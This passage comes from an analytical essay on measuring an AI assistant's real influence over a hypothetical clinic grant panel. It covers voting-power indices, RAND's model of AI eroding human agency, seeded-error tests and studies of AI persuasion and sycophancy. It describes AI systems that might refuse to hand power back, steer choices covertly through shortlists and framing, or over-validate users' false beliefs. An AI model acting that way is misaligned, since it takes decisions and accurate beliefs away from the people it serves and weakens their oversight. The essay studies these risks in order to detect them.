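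This evidence also has limits. The department said it worried that Anthropic's restrictions might make a model stop working during an operation, but officials may have thought this unlikely in the short run. If they had believed that Claude was falsifying intelligence, they would probably have accepted the disruption and removed it much faster. The seven months therefore show how long the department took when it judged the danger tolerable, and an emergency removal might look quite different.

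The more an organisation depends on a system, the more danger it is in if the system fails or its supplier withdraws it, so a system can be both essential and a risk. Before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it contradictory to threaten the company both with designation as a security risk and with a law that would treat Claude as essential to national security, but the two are compatible as claims about dependence.

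### Outages and drills

When an AI service fails for a few hours, its customers go through a small, unplanned withdrawal test, without the advance notice that Pentagon staff had. Customers can record which tasks stopped, which ones staff moved to another tool or did by hand, and how long it took staff to finish the first task some other way.

Outages are most useful for revealing hidden dependence. If a payroll program stops working when an AI service goes down, the program relies on that service, even if the service isn't on the organisation's list of suppliers. Outages are much less useful for measuring how long a replacement would take, because most people just wait for the service to return.

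The cost of a short outage also gives a poor estimate of the cost of a long one. At £40,000 a month, the health authority loses about £1,300 a day on average. But a one-day failure just after a funding round might cost it nothing, since the work can wait, while the same failure the day before a vote could delay ten awards. An evaluator should compare several outages at different points in the funding cycle before drawing conclusions.

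A drill can provide measurements that outages don't. Twice a year, the authority could give the forty applications from an old round to its second supplier and time how long the supplier takes to produce usable briefs and a ranking. Analysts would then check both systems' briefs for errors without knowing which system wrote which. If each drill costs £5,000, the authority would spend £10,000 a year, well below the £24,000 that the backup saves on average, provided that the second supplier charges little for staying available.

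Organisations have to repeat drills because the results go out of date. A supplier may replace its model with one that ranks clinics differently, or the authority may change its application form. The second supplier may be slower in a real emergency than in a drill, since other customers of the failed service could turn to it on the same day.

The authority should also test its staff. In every round, two people could assess five of the forty applications by hand before seeing the assistant's briefs. This would show whether anyone can still do the work and how long it takes them, and the practice would help them keep the skill. Multiplying their hours by eight gives a rough estimate of the hours a whole round would take without an AI system.

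## Measuring the authority of a system that only advises

The clinic panel's AI assistant has no vote, and a health authority with a tested backup could replace it within a month. Its recommendations can still determine which clinics get money if enough members follow them. Its authority depends on the panel's voting rule and on how readily members accept recommendations they should reject.

### The chance of being pivotal

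A voter is pivotal when changing their vote would change the result. The Banzhaf measure of a voter's power is the probability that the voter is pivotal if everyone else votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the idea to a 1946 paper by L. S. Penrose. Other scholars overlooked Penrose's work for so long that several, including the American jurist John Banzhaf, reinvented parts of it.

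The number of votes someone holds can be a poor guide to this probability. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. Every other member had two or four votes and a proposal needed 12, so Luxembourg's single vote could never affect the outcome. The assistant has no vote but may still have power over the outcome.

Felsenthal and Machover treat people who always vote together as one voter. In the same way, a member who always follows the assistant in effect gives it her vote. Suppose two members do this. The assistant then controls two votes, and it is pivotal when two or three of the other five members vote yes, because its two votes then decide whether the total reaches four. That happens in 20 of the 32 ways in which five people can vote, so the assistant's power is 0.63. For b followers, with b no greater than 4, the formula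 is

power = Σ C(7 − b, k) / 2⁷⁻ᵇ, for k = 4 − b to 3.

| Members who always follow the assistant | Assistant's chance of being pivotal | Chance for each of the other members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The assistant has no formal votes in any row. The last column shows that followers reduce their colleagues' power as well as their own. With three followers on the panel, a member who reads all forty applications and decides for herself is pivotal only one time in eight.

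The assistant can have power even if no member always follows it. If all seven members independently follow it half of the time and otherwise vote at random, its chance of being pivotal is 0.86, about the same as if three members always followed it. If each follows it one time in five, the chance is 0.42, higher than if one member always followed it. An evaluator who looks only for members who always defer could miss most of the assistant's power.

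Some members may follow the assistant without knowing it. *Measuring satisfaction in societies with opinion leaders and mediators* (2016) describes "influence games", in which a group wins if its support spreads through a network to enough other people. If the chair always follows the assistant and two colleagues always follow the chair, the assistant controls three votes, even if those colleagues have never read its briefs.

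One objection is that people don't vote at random. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption of random voting on American and European elections and rejected it. If people voted at random, the chance of casting a decisive vote would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In the election data, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, because large electorates produce fewer close results than random voting would.

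A panel of seven is too small for that difference to matter much, but the assumption that the other members vote by coin toss still matters. If each of the five other members votes yes with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5, the assistant's advice to its two followers decides the vote 26 percent of the time instead of 63 percent. The assistant matters most for borderline clinics, on which the other members disagree.

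Felsenthal and Machover reply to this kind of objection that the measure is meant to isolate the power that a voting rule gives someone, not to describe how known people will vote on known issues. This makes it useful for designing rules and as a benchmark for actual power. By that standard the assistant has no power, and every value above zero in the table comes from the members' habits. With voting records, an evaluator can replace the coin tosses with a count of how often the independent members were so divided that the followers settled the result. The bottom row would stay the same, since four followers win however the others vote.

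### The RAND model of decisive coalitions

The Banzhaf measure gives the power of one voter at a time. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look instead at the groups that can decide an outcome. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, where a coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

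They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. On the clinic panel, any four members form a minimal coalition, so there are 35. If we again count complete followers as part of the assistant, the figures change as follows.

| Complete followers | Minimal coalitions | Coalitions that include the assistant | Size of the smallest |
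|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 35 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three followers, the assistant needs only one more vote, and the independent members can outvote it only if all four agree. A fourth follower would let it decide every vote alone.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI erodes human agency:

- Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in decisions. If the authority cut the panel to three members, any two could decide.
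- AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. If the assistant took over a retiring member's seat, 20 of the 35 minimal coalitions would include it.
- AI agenda control means that AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

An assistant with followers best fits the second description, even though it has no seat on the panel. In the table, one follower who always takes its advice gives the assistant the same power as a seat would.

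In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An evaluator can't tell from the number of coalitions alone how close a group is to losing human control, and so needs all three metrics. If the panel required unanimity, for example, it would also have a single minimal coalition, but that coalition would contain all seven members.

The words "for all choices" also matter, because with four followers the assistant decides every clinic award, but the health authority can still switch it off or dissolve the panel. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) gives three reasons the loss could become irreversible in the end state. The AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing systems from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

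For high-stakes decisions, Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. The clinic panel would pass easily, since every coalition its rules recognise has at least four people in it, but it would pass even if four members accepted whatever the assistant recommended. A useful threshold would have to count only members who exercise their own judgement, which is much harder to check than attendance.

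### Gradual disempowerment

The RAND model puts part of an older, informal argument into mathematical form. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control through a long series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. People control the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly through implicit influence, because these systems have needed human workers, buyers and citizens to function. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence may weaken. In one of their cases, politicians nominally decide but look to AI for advice, as the clinic panel does on a smaller scale.

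Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others. For example, economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and cultural change alters economic and political behaviour. Coalition counts could show that people matter less in each area, but they wouldn't explain why the losses spread. The informal argument covers more, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that measures of human influence lack reference points. The end state provides one, because an evaluator can ask how far an institution is from it.

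*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A forecast of disempowerment may well depend on that assumption, but an evaluator can use the RAND metrics without accepting the forecast, because they count who can currently make which decisions.

What the metrics do need is data, and most of it isn't in any rulebook. For the clinic panel, an evaluator would have to know:

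- how each member would have voted without the recommendation;
- how often each member accepts a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected;
- which members follow one another;
- which clinics the panel never discussed, and who left them out.

Felsenthal and Machover warn that data on voters' preferences and influence over one another are rarely accurate enough to give reliable figures for actual voting power. The assistant is easier to study in one respect, because an evaluator can change its recommendations and see what the members do.

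### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the most readily available evidence of deference. Boudreaux suggests tracking it together with how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. But one would expect a low override rate both from a careful panel with an accurate adviser and from a panel that barely reads the briefs.

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the panel rejects, and w the share of sound ones that it rejects by mistake. Then

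override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w.

Suppose two panels each review 1,000 recommendations from an assistant and override 20, all of them mistaken. The first panel caught every mistake its assistant made. The second panel's assistant made 100 mistakes, so 80 bad recommendations took effect, even though both panels had the same 2 percent override rate.

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 6 percent to 2 percent after the supplier installs a better model, members may be checking less, or there may be less to correct. Reading times can help, since someone who spends forty seconds on a ten-page application can't have checked much of it. But longer reading times don't necessarily mean better checking, because an expert may spot a problem in a few minutes that a careful beginner would miss in an hour.

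### Seeded errors

A seeded-error test can distinguish the two panels. Suppose a panel overrides 20 of 1,000 ordinary recommendations but catches only 10 of 50 errors that the evaluator planted among them. It lets 80 percent of the planted errors through, so accurate advice can't fully explain its low override rate.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the panel missed. If the panel catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, and all 20 of its overrides were justified, the assistant made about 20/0.2 = 100 real errors, of which 80 took effect. The estimate is imprecise because only 50 errors were planted. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 11 to 33 percent, so the assistant could have made from about 60 to 180 real errors.

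The evaluator should compare the panel's rejection rates for planted errors and ordinary recommendations before calling it inattentive. In this example, the panel rejected 20 percent of the planted errors and 2 percent of the ordinary recommendations, so at least one member was reading the briefs. A panel that rejected 20 percent of everything at random would catch just as many planted errors without understanding any of them.

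Recording each member's vote is also useful, because a majority vote can magnify deference just as it can magnify persuasion. If each member independently accepts 65 percent of planted errors, the panel accepts 80 percent, but if each accepts 35 percent, the panel accepts 20 percent. Training that makes each member somewhat more careful could therefore make the panel much more careful.

Panel members who miss an error may be deferring to the assistant, or they may not know enough to recognise the error. The evaluator can distinguish the two by giving the same faulty case to comparable people without a recommendation. If these people spot the problem 70 percent of the time and panel members catch it 20 percent of the time after reading the assistant's advice, the advice probably accounts for most of the gap. If both groups catch it 20 percent of the time, the panel needs better information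 or training, and removing the assistant wouldn't help.

The planted errors should vary in size, because the largest one that gets through indicates how much latitude the assistant has. Choosing at random which clinics the errors favour keeps the test from depending on any particular goal. Someone must withdraw every planted recommendation before the authority pays out any money.

### Threat images in airport screening

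Airports already use planted errors on a large scale. Security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage rarely see a real bomb, so their ordinary record shows little about whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of some passengers' bags. Regulators in many countries require it, and it is also used to identify officers who detect too few threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

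Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe the messages an officer receives during threat image projection. If she doesn't react to a projected image within a set time, she gets a message saying she missed it. She also gets a message when she finds a projected image, and when she raises an alarm over a bag without one. The evaluator thus learns how often she misses projected threats and how often she reports something the system did not insert.

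Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, conclude that the method measures an officer's performance reliably and validly if the images are challenging enough and each officer is tested on about 100 of them. Easy images would make nearly everyone look competent, and with too few images the result would depend too much on luck.

Each member of the clinic panel would need 50 rounds to judge 100 planted errors, because each round of forty applications contains only two. An evaluator could pool the verdicts of all seven members, which would give 105 verdicts on 15 errors within eight rounds. That would estimate the panel's average but not any one member's performance, and seven verdicts on the same error contain less information than seven verdicts on different ones. Raising the share of planted errors to half would be faster, but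 members would soon notice that something was wrong with the assistant.

Another difficulty is making the test realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had officers rate a representative sample of projected images, because some contain visual artefacts or show implausible situations, which could make the method less effective. A planted brief could also seem unrealistic if a person wrote it in a style unlike the assistant's. It would be better to have the assistant write the brief from an application in which the evaluator has altered a figure or hidden a relevant fact.

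Seeded errors work best for false statements, arithmetic mistakes and clear breaches of the authority's own criteria, where the right answer is as definite as whether a bag contains a projected gun. They are less useful for finding out whether members defer to the assistant on questions of priority, such as whether a rural clinic deserves money more than an urban one. People can reasonably disagree about such questions, so the evaluator has no agreed answer to compare with the members' votes.

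### Experiments on reliance

Researchers have also studied deference in experiments where they know the right answer to every case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies, which averaged about 309 participants. In 20 of them, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their decision.

This order separates agreement from influence. If a member has already written down a different choice and then changes it, the advice is the likely reason. Boudreaux follows a similar rule in his own work, setting out his ideas before asking a model anything because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

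The design supports two measures that Raees and Papangelis attribute to Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who is wrong at first switches to the right answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who is right at first resists the advice when the AI is wrong. Someone who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

An invented example shows why simpler measures fail. Two panel members each judge 100 old applications, deciding only whether to fund them. The assistant judges 80 correctly. Alone, each member judges 70 correctly; the assistant also gets 56 of those right but gets the other 14 wrong. After seeing the assistant's advice, each member changes 20 decisions.

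| Measure | Member A | Member B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after advice | 20 | 20 |
| Final agreement with the assistant | 82% | 82% |
| Switches to correct advice when wrong at first | 18 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Resists wrong advice when right at first | 12 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Correct final decisions | 86 | 72 |

Both members override 18 percent of the recommendations. Member A gains 16 correct decisions from the advice, while Member B gains two, because B changed nine right decisions to wrong ones. Eight of the studies in the review measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither rate measures whether people were right to agree or switch.

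Raees and Papangelis's review is a good reason not to accept a survey of the panel's trust in place of a test. They conclude that measured trust does not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may trust a system highly because it usually agrees with them, without checking whether it is right. The review classifies the studies' methods but does not pool their results, so it does not estimate how weak the connection between trust and appropriate reliance is.

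The experiments also tested ways to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, with mixed results. Methods that force people to think before they accept advice, or that offer a second opinion, helped them use the advice appropriately. Showing the AI's uncertainty made no clear difference, and neither did explanations based on examples or on the features the AI had considered. Some studies found that explanations increased over-reliance. So an assistant that gives reasons for each ranking, as the panel's does in its briefs, isn't necessarily easier to check.

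People also seem to check more when mistakes have serious consequences. In one comparison, they relied on AI less uncritically when it could keep them from sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they were judging the sentiment of a tweet. Officials usually have even more at stake, but people who lack expertise tend to rely more on AI as tasks become more complex.

The studies don't show which tendency would prevail on a panel. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, a limitation noted in about half, and seven used a simulated AI. Most also measured reliance at a single point instead of tracking how it develops, so they show little about reliance after two years of mostly good advice.

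The health authority could run the same kind of experiment with its own members and old applications, but it shouldn't ask for an independent decision every time. Members normally read the briefs first, and writing down a choice before seeing the advice may make them more resistant to it. For a random half of the applications, members could decide first and then see the recommendation. For the rest, they would see it from the start, as usual. If they accept more planted errors when they see the recommendation from the start, then asking for a decision first understates how much they defer in ordinary use, but it also gives the authority an easy way to make them defer less.

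## Measuring control over what decision-makers believe and choose between

A panel can reject an assistant's recommendation, and an evaluator can count how often it does. An assistant that decides which clinics the panel sees can have as much influence without recommending anything. Bachrach and Baratz described this kind of agenda control, which is probably the hardest form of social power to measure.

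### A free choice from three clinics

Suppose ten clinics apply for one grant, and the seven panel members would all rank them in the same order if they read every application. An AI assistant picks three clinics for a shortlist and writes an accurate brief on each. The panel then freely funds its favourite of the three.

If the assistant shortlists the panel's fifth choice alongside its seventh and ninth, the panel will fund its fifth choice. The assistant can do this for any clinic the panel prefers to at least two others, so it can get any of the panel's top eight of the ten clinics funded. In general, by shortlisting k clinics out of n, it can get any of the panel's top n − k + 1 funded.

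The table shows the assistant's POWER for lists of different lengths. As before, the assistant's goal gives each clinic an independent reward between 0 and 1. We also assume that the assistant knows the panel's ranking.

| Clinics on the shortlist | What the assistant can secure | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any of the ten | 0.91 |
| 3 | Any of the panel's top eight | 0.89 |
| 5 | Any of the panel's top six | 0.86 |
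| 9 | Either of the panel's top two | 0.67 |
| 10 | Only the panel's first choice | 0.50 |

Shortlisting three clinics gives the assistant almost as much power as awarding the grant itself. Lengthening the list to five barely helps the panel.

Economists have studied the same arrangement in appointments to office. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) analyses a procedure in which a committee lists k candidates and one person from outside the committee appoints one of them. Many countries still use versions of it. Barberà and Coelho show that the length of the list is one of the factors that affect the balance of power between the committee and the chooser. On the clinic panel, the assistant has the committee's role.

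The assistant's power also depends on how well it knows the panel. If it chose the other two clinics at random, the panel's fifth choice would win only 28 percent of the time and its eighth choice 3 percent. An assistant with a record of the panel's votes over two years could probably get either one chosen much more often.

The measures that work for recommendations don't detect any of this. The override rate doesn't apply, because there is no recommendation to override. The coalition counts in the RAND model stay the same because no member follows the assistant, although the model lists agenda control as a way for people to lose influence. Dahl's M would detect it. For any clinic from the panel's second choice to its eighth, M is 1, the highest possible value, because the clinic is certain to win with the right shortlist and certain to lose without one. But we can calculate M only because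 the example includes the panel's full ranking.

### The missing comparison

On a real panel, nobody knows that ranking. To show agenda control, an evaluator would need to know what the members would have chosen without the assistant, but they can't report a preference for a clinic they never read about. If the evaluator asks whether they are happy with the award, they will say yes, because they got their favourite of the three. Planting false statements in the briefs wouldn't reveal the assistant's influence either, since it doesn't depend on any statement being false.

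Checking a shortlist also takes a lot of effort, because someone has to read the seven missing applications, which is the work the shortlist was meant to save. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes research that explains over-reliance on AI as a choice in which people weigh the effort of verifying an answer against the ease of accepting it. If that is right, people will check shortlists less often than they check recommendations.

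Lukes's account of power concerns beliefs and wishes, which raise the same difficulty. A member whose briefs always open with the cost per patient can't say what she would think of a clinic if the briefs opened with travel times instead.

### Experiments on summaries and writing aids

Researchers can make the missing comparison by randomly choosing who sees AI-generated text. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved readers' attitudes towards the summary's stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also shifted support for related policies, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect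 on it. Attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, so the order of the panel's briefs may matter too.

People are poor judges of this kind of influence. In an experiment reported in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people read product reviews and AI summaries like the ones on Amazon. Both affected their opinions of the products. Participants said they preferred the reviews but often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

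Summaries can also reduce bias. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared AI summaries of news articles with the originals and found the summaries less partisan, less negative and less angry. An official who reads the summaries might get a calmer picture than one who reads the articles. The articles supported about 83 percent of the summaries' sentences, but checking each sentence against its source can't reveal a fact that the summary left out. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of about 15 percent of the texts they summarised, and one small model changed 34.5 percent. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

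AI can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text for only one side. The suggestions affected both what these people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

Many of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a larger test in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants and using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments. In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured it. On a five-point scale, their views ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position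 than those of people who wrote alone. People who only read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing moved less, so new information alone didn't explain the effect.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded people's views weeks in advance. Views again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's views didn't change. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards made a difference.

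Half a point is about an eighth of the scale's range, roughly the size of the shifts that chatbots achieve in open argument, although the topics and participants differed. Yet about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The effect appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether months of writing with such a tool would add to the shift.

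In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people as they watched replays of their writing sessions, and by analysing logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When a writer paused for about two seconds, a suggestion appeared, and the writer switched from thinking of ideas to judging the assistant's. Many accepted suggestions simply because they didn't disagree with them, then adapted them to their own experience. One participant had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

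Bhat and colleagues found that people who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after accounting for the suggested text those people had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could reject or edit every sentence. Similarly, the clinic panel's members can turn down any clinic on the shortlist, which makes the choice feel free, but they only judge the clinics on that list.

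In practice, people edit AI text very little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political issues, and an AI model turned these opinions into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23 percent, usually slightly. Some of the unedited paragraphs were presumably accurate, so this figure doesn't show how often people accepted an opinion they didn't hold.

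### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In most of the experiments on writing aids, researchers had deliberately biased the tools. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use instead, analysing about 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They looked for three kinds of distortion:

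- Reality distortion means that a person comes to hold false beliefs. For example, the AI might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion means that a person's judgements stop reflecting their own values, for instance because they let the AI decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion means that a person acts against their own values, such as by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote and that doesn't express what they feel.

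A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it.

A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. It also rated four factors that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability. To protect privacy, the researchers read AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

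| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| Reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | About 1 in 6,000 |

Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of this kind.

Rates were much higher on personal topics. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent for software development. The rate for legal and government topics was about 3 percent, according to a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study. The 8 percent figure includes moderate cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

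Most often, the AI agreed too readily with what users already believed, sometimes using words like "CONFIRMED". It seldom invented facts. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got and rarely objected to them.

These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. On 50 conversations that people also rated, the classifier gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. That is good agreement, but severe cases are so rare that even a few false alarms would noticeably inflate their rate. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, about two-thirds of the conversations it rated severe would be false alarms, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. The small model also probably discarded about 12 percent of the moderate and severe cases,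 which would lower the rates.

#### User approval and the rise over time

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, and these users often said they regretted it. But approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A panel's satisfaction with its assistant is therefore weak evidence that the assistant informs it well.

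Training models to win such approval might make distortion more common. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common, so the model did little to discourage them.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations:

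- Users may have moved towards riskier topics. They did, but the rate also rose within those topics, so this can't be the whole explanation.
- New models may have behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase took several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump.
- People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with an AI.
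- The people who rate conversations may have changed. As models improved, fewer users may have complained about simple failures, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample even if they were no more common overall.

The data can't separate these explanations. The last one makes it especially hard to treat the trend as a warning, because it would produce a rise without any change in how AI affects people.

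#### What single transcripts can't show

Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell what a user had believed beforehand, what else the user read, or what happened afterward. For example, a user who asked for a break-up message may have decided to leave months earlier. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the AI.

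The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Some might have got the same reassurance from a friend or an internet forum.

The method would probably miss agenda control. If the assistant shortlisted the panel's three least favourite clinics and described each one accurately, a classifier given only the conversation would have no false statement, moral verdict or ready-made decision to flag. To detect the problem, it would also need the other seven applications and some information about what the panel wanted.

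### Use by legislators

The Claude study covered consumer accounts, so it provides little evidence about officials at work. The evidence on legislators comes mostly from journalists. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that staff in the US Congress draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that congressional lawyers say fixing these drafts takes longer than writing them did. Engadget's Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, cites a Politico report that error-filled AI-generated bills have swamped the House Office of Legislative Counsel. Sharma and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of parliamentary speeches, which concluded that members of the British House of Commons almost certainly use ChatGPT to write some of theirs.

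Use is uneven, however. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices have chatbots such as ChatGPT but aren't allowed to use more advanced AI tools. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) describe members who write rules for AI but don't use it themselves.

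None of these reports shows that AI changed what a law does. The House lawyers provide a check on AI drafts that the clinic panel lacks, but they have complained about errors. If the findings from the experiments on writing aids apply here, a first draft may also influence which provisions a bill contains, and a lawyer who corrects the wording has no particular reason to ask which provisions are missing.

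### Ways to supply a comparison

The health authority could ask two analysts to read all ten applications and each draw up a shortlist of three, without seeing the assistant's list or each other's. The evaluator needs two analysts to see how much sensible people disagree. Lists drawn at random would share 0.9 clinics on average. If the analysts' lists usually share two clinics with each other but only one with the assistant's, the assistant is selecting on some other basis. Its choices may still be right, and the analysts may have biases of their own. The method also requires as much reading as working without an assistant.

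A version that takes less work is to add one omitted clinic, chosen at random, to the assistant's shortlist and see whether the panel funds it. If the best clinic on the shortlist is the panel's r-th choice overall, the panel prefers r − 1 of the seven omitted clinics to it, and will fund the added clinic with probability (r − 1)/7. This probability is zero if the shortlist contains the panel's favourite and 57 percent if its best clinic is the panel's fifth choice. If the shortlist always led the panel to its fifth choice, five such tests would almost certainly reveal this, but if it always led to the second choice, they would have only a 54 percent chance of doing so. Someone other than the assistant has to write the brief on the added clinic, because the assistant could make it look unattractive.

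Both tests measure what the assistant has done, but it may be able to do much more. To test this, an evaluator could pick a target at random from a set of old applications, shortlist it with two weaker clinics, and record whether any member asks about the clinics left out. A member who knows the region might notice that its only maternity clinic is missing. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) used a related design, comparing a neutral assistant with one that seemed neutral while discussing four options but had instructions to steer the user towards one of them.

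An evaluator could also give some members briefs from one AI system and the rest briefs from a different one. If the two groups reach different conclusions about the same clinics, at least one system is influencing its readers, though the evaluator can't tell which. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two systems may omit the same things. Bhat and colleagues note that language models often reflect the dominant values in their training data. The groups would also have to vote or fill in a questionnaire before talking to each other.

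Several systems could also share the work of making the shortlist. *Balancing the power to appoint officers* (Barberà and Coelho, 2017) studies shortlists that several proposers draw up by voting. A simpler arrangement would let three systems nominate one clinic each. If any system nominates the panel's favourite, the panel will fund it whatever the other two do. This protection fails if all three systems misjudge the panel in the same way.

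Slow changes in what people believe or value need a longer comparison. An authority with twelve panels could draw lots to give six of them the assistant in January and the other six in July. For half a year, the waiting panels would show how awards and opinions develop without it. Without a draw, other differences between the groups could be mistaken for the assistant's effect. Comparing laws from the House and the Senate, for example, would reveal little about AI's influence, because the chambers differ in many ways besides their access to it. Even with a draw, members of the waiting panels might use chatbots of their own, and twelve panels are too few to detect a small effect. The comparison also ends in July, when all the panels have the assistant, so it can't measure the effects of several years of use.

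Finally, an evaluator can test members' beliefs against known facts. After a funding round in which some members read only the briefs and others read the full applications, all of them would answer the same questions, such as which clinic serves the most patients without a car. If the brief readers make more mistakes, and the mistakes mostly favour one type of clinic, the briefs are probably the cause. Someone who hasn't seen the briefs should write the questions, or the questions may cover only the facts the assistant included. Facts alone don't settle whether travel time matters more than cost, so the authority would also have to ask members how they weigh the two, both before they start using the assistant and each year afterwards, and compare their answers with those of panels that don't have it yet.

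## Telling power-seeking apart from being useful

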